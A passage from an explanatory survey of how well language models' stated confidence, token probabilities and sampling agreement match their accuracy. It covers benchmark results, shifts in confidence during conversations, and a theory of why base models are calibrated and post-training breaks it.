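In the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one. They took the idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Discrimination, or how well confidence identifies the answers worth keeping, improved much less. On SciQ, a measure of it rose only from 0.752, with ten repeated answers, to 0.763. Asking the model to reason step by step before stating its confidence did not help. The main result also had exceptions. For example, Claude 1's stated confidence on SciQ had a higher ECE with one guess (0.265)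 than its repeated answers did (0.216).

Tian and colleagues also tested phrases, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". To turn a phrase into a number, they used either a survey of what 123 people took it to mean or how often answers with that phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. On SciQ, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the measured accuracies, which don't assume that the model uses the phrases as people do.

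Xiong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year. On school mathematics problems, the models they tested mostly stated confidence values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was well below that. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was often better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated answers, because an ECE of 0.2 or more on TruthfulQA is still poor calibration.

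Much of Xiong and colleagues' work tested combinations of a prompt, a way of drawing several answers and a rule for turning those answers into one confidence estimate. One rule weights each answer by its stated confidence. If three answers are Sugeno at 80%, Sugeno at 90% and Hopfield at 60%, the confidence in Sugeno is (80 + 90)/(80 + 90 + 60), or about 0.74. Counting the answers without weighting them gives 0.67. They also tried giving the model a misleading hint, expecting it to change its answer more readily when unsure. No combination was consistently best. Methods that used token probabilities did somewhat better in their comparison, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, but both figures are close to chance.

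Some evaluators still score replies that contain no readable confidence number. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) counts each of them as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence, a deliberately harsh rule that makes stated confidence look worse.

### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand questions through the model, records the activations at one point in the network, and marks the model's answers right or wrong. The researcher then trains the probe to predict those marks from the activations. On the award question, the probe could give a confidence of 0.74 before the model started writing its answer.

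Kadavath and colleagues developed an early relative of this method, called P(IK) for "I know", which predicts whether the model will be able to answer a question. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network. The model answered each training question 30 times, and the target was the fraction of answers that were right. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions. On story completion, it was only 0.606 after training on trivia alone, but 0.853 once the training included story completion. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simpler probe on the final activations without changing the model. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data.

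Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that such a predictor may have learned only which questions are hard, and this applies to probes too. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers would disagree, and looked for the first layer at which this worked. In nine of 11 cases with factual questions, the probe at that layer was no better than a classifier based on the words in the question.

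### Whether the confidence depends on the answer

A probe that takes only the question as input must assign the same confidence to different answers to that question, such as Sugeno and Hopfield. The usual metrics may not reveal this. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a method that uses the exact difficulty of each question but ignores the answer. It still scored well, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

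They then tested ten real methods on 11 models and four sets of questions. For each question, the model gave ten answers, and the researchers measured how much further apart the confidences were for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. They call this sensitivity. The averages on SciQ and on PopQA, a set of factual questions, were:

| Method | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
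| P(IK), reads the question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Token probability | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Stated confidence barely changed when a model gave a different answer to the same question. When the confidence is high, this must be an error. A model that gives 90% to Sugeno on one occasion and 90% to Hopfield on another is far too confident in at least one of them. Xia and colleagues left out sampling agreement because their test itself relies on repeated answers.

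Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found the same weakness by putting an answer into the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. Correct answers received 0.056 more confidence, on average, than plausible wrong answers taken from other models. In 46% of pairs the two answers received equal confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, switching from an alternative form to the standard one raised confidence by 0.114, which is more than the average gap between correct and wrong answers.

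Even with these results, stated confidence can help decide which questions need checking, because it is often enough to know that a question is hard. The results are a stronger objection to using stated confidence to choose between two answers to the same question.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement on 100 TriviaQA questions (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). They tested two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered each question and stated its confidence, then answered the question three more times. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and removed one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, which left 99.

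Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. Averaging the two measures raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926, but either change could be due to chance.

Agreement did badly because the models often repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers matched the first. A right answer can at best tie with these errors, because they already have full agreement, and AUROC counts a tie as half. DeepSeek's AUROC therefore could not have been higher than (4 × 0.5 + 5)/9, or about 0.78, even if agreement had ranked every right answer above the other five errors.

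More samples would not solve this. Suppose a model has learned a false fact and gives the same wrong name 95% of the time. If its first answer is that name, three further answers will all match it with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. With a thousand further answers, agreement will settle near 0.95, which accurately estimates how often the model gives this name but not how likely the name is to be right. Repeating the question averages out the randomness in choosing tokens, but not the errors the model learned in training.

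The comparison is small, and Meyer and colleagues accept that their study lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. A confidence estimate based on three further answers is also very coarse, because it can take only four values.

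Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, found agreement between samples more informative than stated confidence. But they drew ten samples from small models that got most of the questions wrong, whereas DeepSeek and Sonnet got more than 90% right. Weak models probably make more arbitrary errors, which sampling can detect because the answers vary. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones they repeat across samples, which would make agreement less useful. Neither study tested this explanation, which would require applying the same methods to weak and strong models.

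### The same answer under a different request

A model's confidence in the same answer can change with the prompt. Kim and Kang measured this effect on token probabilities, using four sets of questions and five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

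In one version, that text was just the question. In the other, it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. The average token probability was 0.149 with the bare question and 0.732 with the original prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the average AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both cases. On average, therefore, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than token probability did with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. The effect also appeared in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

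Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly. When Kim and Kang told the models to give only a short answer, in a prompt that didn't mention confidence, token probability was already slightly ahead. This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to starting with a bare name, even if it would go on to give that name. On multiple-choice questions answered by letter, changing the prompt never changed which measure had the higher AUROC.

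This helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether token probability or stated confidence is better. Some measured token probability with the prompt that produced the answer, some with a prompt that also asked for a confidence, and some did not specify the prompt. "P(True)" also refers to different measurements. It was originally a token probability, but Tian and colleagues estimated it from repeated replies, and Meyer and colleagues use the name for a number that the model writes in a second call.

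Stated confidence also depends on the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked small Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The third format scored a right answer at 1 point, a wrong answer at −2 and a pass at 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. When the models had rated an answer 90 or more out of 100, they still passed 27% of the time.

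By contrast, Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed when they reworded the prompt. But their rewordings were much milder, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". Stated confidence that is nearly always high will also look stable under almost any test. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or above.

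Meyer and colleagues measured how rewording a request for confidence could change a decision. Each model had first answered a question, then stated its confidence in a second call. The researchers asked for that confidence again with two equivalent prompts, one for the chance that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and one for the chance that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, depending on the model and the prompt, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

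On 99 questions, that is between four and nine answers. If a company used the threshold to decide which answers a person should check, rewording one sentence could change whether nine of DeepSeek's answers were checked, as many as it got wrong in total. Some of the changes in Sonnet's confidence may be ordinary variation between calls, because the researchers could not turn off its random sampling.

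Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold with the same prompt the system will use in practice. They also advise researchers who compare token probability with stated confidence to publish the full prompt for each, how they combined token probabilities, and how they marked answers. If the system will judge answers from another source, such as a different model, its confidence needs calibrating on answers from that source.

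## How well calibrated are current models?

The best models' stated confidence is now fairly close to their accuracy on moderately hard questions. On very hard questions, most models are still much too confident, and small models can overstate their accuracy by 60 percentage points or more. These measurements come mainly from outside researchers and public leaderboards, because developers often leave calibration out of their documents.

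### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. ffrench-Constant wrote the questions, and the team keeps them private so that they can't end up in training data. There are 50 of each kind:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
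- mathematics in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The table shows averages over the three runs. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the Brier score that a model with the same accuracy, a, would get by stating that accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This score equals a(1 − a), the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula.

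| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
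| GPT-5 Nano | 0.705 | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
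| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The study compares the models with a calibrated guesser, which picks an option at random and always states 25%. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had worse scores.

That comparison is harsher than it looks, because the guesser's score benefits from how predictably it is wrong. The uncertainty term is largest for a model that gets half its answers right, and smaller for one that gets only a quarter right. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the guesser, but clearly better than it would have if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched the score it would have got that way, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse,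 so by this second standard the stated confidence of these three models was of no benefit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. Their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, and each model's score varied between runs by more than the difference between the two. The last column separates them better, because Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Opus's confidence contributed about twice as much to its score. GPT-5 at standard effort had the lowest ECE of any model, just ahead of Opus. But ECE can't reliably rank the leaders here, because with 200 questions in ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05.

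Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score. Newer models did not always score better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, had the worst score of all. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong.

Models were also sometimes underconfident. On the unknowable questions, the better models typically stated 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) also reports that Opus 4.6 is too cautious as a forecasting agent.

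The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It shows that a person can match the best models on this test, but it is weak evidence about people in general.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test, developed by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety with contributions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. About a quarter of its 2,500 questions are multiple-choice, and models are prompted for a final answer and a confidence, as in SimpleQA. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. To calculate it, an evaluator squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, takes the weighted average of the squares, and takes the square root of that average. This equals the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score, given here in percentage points.

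The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results from the February 2026 leaderboard. The last column, again calculated from the accuracies, shows roughly what the calibration error would be if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
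| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

The more accurate models have smaller calibration errors, partly because higher accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that gets 5% right can be overconfident by up to 95 points, while one that gets 46% right can be overconfident by at most 54. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 50 is therefore not much of an improvement on the older models, since it is close to the 54 it would have if it never expressed doubt. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were less accurate but did more to lower their confidence.

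Models with similar accuracy on very hard questions can differ greatly in calibration. As of autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39. The next two got 46.5% and 46.4% right, but their errors were 20 and 51. Lower down, a model with 21.6% accuracy had an error of 72 and one with 20.3% had an error of 34. One model's error of 20 shows that the highest errors are not inevitable. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new entry in fourth place.

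These errors are larger than they would be on an ordinary exam because of how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted a short-answer question for human review only if several leading models had got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. A model could be perfectly calibrated on all the submissions, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If a filter then kept only the questions that model got wrong, its confidence in those answers would still be 80%, but none of them would be right. Most models on today's leaderboard are newer than the ones used in the filter, but the same questions will tend to mislead them.

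Mistakes in the answer key also count against the models, because a correct answer given at 95% confidence is scored as a confident mistake. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organisers partly replicated this finding. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a separate, corrected version called HLE-Rolling.

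### Smaller models on MMLU-Pro

Small models show the largest gaps relative to a test's difficulty. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audits open models that can run on a single graphics card. Its main results on confidence concern five assistants with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. After each answer, a second prompt asked for the model's confidence in it as a decimal between 0 and 1.

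| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, or roughly 85% for Llama and 98% for Mistral. Random guessing would get 10% of these questions right, and Gemma got only 16%. The models' token probabilities for the answer letters were much less extreme. Llama's were close to its accuracy, so they reflected its low chance of success even though its stated confidence did not.

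Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a percentage. All five models remained overconfident, and the result changed by less than 0.10 for four of them, so the overconfidence does not depend on the wording of one prompt.

The scoring method may account for some of this overconfidence. The audit scored answers by their first character. On another test, ARC-Challenge, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, this method marked replies that began with a word such as "Let" as wrong regardless of their final answer, and measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%. Scoring the same replies with a better method recovered nearly all of the loss. But even if the true MMLU-Pro accuracies were twice the reported ones, stated confidence would still exceed them by about 30 points or more.

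On ARC-Challenge and three easier classification tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse, so results from the same small models can lead to quite different conclusions about stated confidence.

### Why the results differ

Measured calibration depends most obviously on the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench, with confidence slightly too low, but an RMS calibration error of 0.46 on Humanity's Last Exam. The different measures can't explain this difference. The gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is at most 1, so squaring it never makes it larger. An RMS error of 0.46 therefore means an ECE of at least 0.46², or about 0.21, with the same bins, which is still well above 0.069.

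A model that states 90% confidence for every answer can seem well or badly calibrated depending on the test. It is underconfident by 8 points on a test where it gets 98% right, perfectly calibrated where it gets 90% right, and overconfident by 65 points where it gets 25% right. Some real models come close to this behaviour, such as the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Easy questions hide this failure to adjust confidence, as in Meyer and colleagues' TriviaQA comparison, where high confidence was usually justified.

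*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right, but all except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident on school science and reading questions.

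These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers designed a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. It gives the model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the actual probability, so the result doesn't depend on how answers are graded or on when a particular person happens to die.

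When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than their accuracy did. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. Some of the effect would appear in any noisy estimate, because confidence that follows accuracy only loosely will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that the confidence of three older models responded even less to difficulty than people's does.

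The size of the effect varied widely between models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as the task became harder. On their scale, a value near 1 means that confidence barely changes with difficulty, and a value near 0 means that it follows difficulty closely. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80% on a test where it scored 53%. DeepSeek-R1 had a value of 0.053.

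The five reasoning models, including R1, were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Their stated confidences were also less often multiples of five (61%, compared with 91% for the chat models). The chat group included older and smaller models, which may explain part of the difference. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are a closer comparison because they share a base model, and R1 had an ECE of 0.031 against 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 also did worse at low reasoning effort than at standard or high effort, though by little more than the variation between runs.

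Reasoning models can still be poorly calibrated on other questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest ECE of any model on LifeEval, at 0.025, but its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.198. LifeEval is unusual because its prompts give the margin of error, which indicates how hard each question is. When a model miscounts the words in a novel or makes a slip in a long calculation, nothing in the prompt indicates that an error is likely.

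The prompts differ too. ConfidenceBench's prompt states that a random guess is worth 25%. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions, which forces the model to consider the alternatives. The MMLU-Pro audit asks only about the answer already given and doesn't mention that a guess among ten options would be right 10% of the time. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between large and small models, but nobody can say how much, because none of the three studies tried the others' prompts on the same model.

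Differences between model families add to the disagreement, since a study of one family could easily reach the opposite conclusion from a study of another. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a set of studies on older models, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Haiku were overconfident every time they predicted their performance before a task, while Claude Sonnet was underconfident both times it did so.

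### Confidence during a conversation

Most of these tests ask for an answer and a confidence once. In a longer conversation, the model's earlier answers are also in its context, and someone may disagree with them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing its earlier answer raised a model's confidence in that answer, while disagreement lowered it. The study measured confidence using token probabilities, corrected for overconfidence, so its results don't directly concern stated confidence.

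The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then received the question again. The second prompt either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model with a given accuracy, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The model keeps no memory between calls, so hiding the first answer left it with no record of its choice, a condition experimenters can't create with human subjects.

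The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the value that Bayes' rule gives. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the two agreed almost exactly on average. When the model's input included its own answer, its confidence was 0.21 too high, although the answer added no new information. When the answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, confidence was 0.30 too low.

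Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

In this example, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma responded to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have. A response that strong would lower the model's confidence here to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Gemma responded only about 10% too strongly to advice that agreed with it.

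With two options, under Bayes' rule, a model should keep its answer when an adviser disagrees if its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. For advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, the thresholds should therefore be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Gemma's were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. Advice from the 50% adviser was no better than chance and should have had no effect, but Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer when its own confidence was below 0.77.

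In a further test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time when shown the wrong one, against 8.8% when shown its real answer, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, and GPT-4o gave too much weight to contrary advice.

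*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open models, tested with three ways of obtaining a confidence, were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appeared in the user's part of the conversation. Moving the model's answer into the user's part before asking for a confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The MMLU-Pro audit asked each model about an answer it had just given, so some of the overconfidence it measured may come from this effect.

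## Why are base models often calibrated, and why does later training undo it?

Post-training usually makes a model more accurate but less well calibrated. In a well-known early case, OpenAI published charts in 2023 of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model's probabilities were close to its accuracy, but they matched much less closely after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

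Comparing two different models can't show what post-training does. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that among answers to US medical licensing questions that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time, but the two models differ in much more than their post-training.

A cleaner test compares the base and post-trained versions of the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* does this for six open models on MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question. It computes ECE over the token probabilities of all four answer letters, not just the chosen one. ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 for the post-trained assistants.

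The prompt format accounts for little of this. Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while base models receive plain text. When the researchers gave the assistants plain text too, the assistants' average ECE was still 0.131 higher than the base models', and their accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher. Adding the chat template raised ECE by only another 0.027.

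### Confidence in a meaning

It is not very surprising that base models are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is one token and pretraining teaches them to predict tokens. Their calibration on open questions is more surprising, because pretraining doesn't score the meaning of a whole answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues define a semantic confidence for this case. They draw 50 answers to a question, sampling each token from the model's own probabilities, and group the answers by meaning, much as for semantic entropy. Suppose 35 answers name Paris, ten name Rome and five name Berlin. The semantic confidence is the sampling agreement of the most common answer, here 35/50, or 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, across questions, this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

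### Why a gap would raise the training loss

Pretraining minimises a loss, which is the log score applied to the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next.

Now suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. An adjustment would help. On each question in the group, multiply the probability of every wording of the most common answer by 6/7, which lowers the total from 0.7 to 0.6, and multiply the probability of everything else by 4/3, which raises it from 0.3 to 0.4. The correct text becomes less probable on 60% of the questions and more probable on the other 40%. On average:

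change in loss = −(0.6 ln(6/7) + 0.4 ln(4/3)) ≈ −0.023

The loss falls, so the original model could have predicted text better. The same holds for a gap of any size in either direction. If the adjustment multiplies the weight of the most common answer by eˢ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, the slope of the loss at s = 0 is c − a, where c is the confidence and a is the accuracy. A small adjustment can therefore lower the loss unless confidence equals accuracy. Kalai and colleagues derive a similar result for a weaker kind of calibration, measured at a single probability threshold.

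A language model can't make this adjustment in one step, however, because it writes one token at a time. The answer "Paris" might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". To make all the Paris answers less likely by the right amount, the model has to change the probabilities of the first token, which requires estimating which answer each opening is likely to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect semantic calibration when a base model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The prediction only has to be accurate about the model's own output, not about which answer is correct.

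### What is proved and what is conjectured

The argument has three steps, with different levels of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss | Full proof, with a version for models that are only nearly calibrated |
| Pretraining leaves no gains that the model could easily learn to make | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker, related claim |
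| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proof that a small addition to the model could carry out the adjustment, but not that training would find it |

The second step is the most important assumption. It seems reasonable because it only requires that the model have no easy improvements left, not that it be the best possible predictor of text. It also helps explain why the image networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of image classifiers often keep training while errors on new images are still falling, even if the loss on those images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and stop before it rises.

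The theory also assumes that the test questions come from the training data and that an answer is correct if it matches the answers found there. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore would not expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. If most writers repeat a myth, a model that predicts their text well will repeat it too, with high semantic confidence.

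A model can look calibrated on a mixed test of geography and sport without being calibrated on either. According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated on each subject if it can predict its own answers and tell which subject a question belongs to. Geography and sport are easy to tell apart, but the condition may fail for differences that are hard to detect from the question, such as whether the model's source for a fact was reliable.

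### The test on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions with more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. The models, mainly from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four question sets were GSM8K (school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math problems), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a short answer, a full sentence or, for math only, a chain of thought.

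Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they gave short answers or full sentences. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. A small model that answers few questions correctly can still have good semantic calibration, as long as its answers vary when it is likely to be wrong.

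Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Their answers to a question agreed with each other more often than the most common answer was right.

Chain of thought also broke calibration in mathematics, but in base models it caused underconfidence. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought end in the correct number, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to various wrong numbers. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Post-trained models that used chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K too, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Base models were calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

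According to the theory, this happens because the model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. To test this, the researchers added a small number of trainable parameters to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained them to give the model's usual final answers immediately, without the working. They did this on GSM8K for each of the three styles, which gave 15 cases. Where the added parameters could accurately reproduce the model's distribution of answers, the original model was well calibrated. Prediction error and calibration error were both large in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model wrote full sentences. This supports the theory, but most of the poorly predicted cases used chain of thought, so the experiment can't rule out that chain of thought affects calibration in some other way.

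### What rewards do to the answers

The proof applies to any training that minimises the same loss, including supervised fine-tuning (post-training on examples of good answers). Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

Rewarding right answers tends to make a model overconfident. Suppose the information in a model supports answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with 40%. To minimise the pretraining loss, the model should write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does. Keeping the 60/40 split earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 on average, while always writing A earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always writing A, with a semantic confidence of 1,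 even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

Three versions of Mistral-7B allow a more direct comparison: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated. This is what the theory predicts, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

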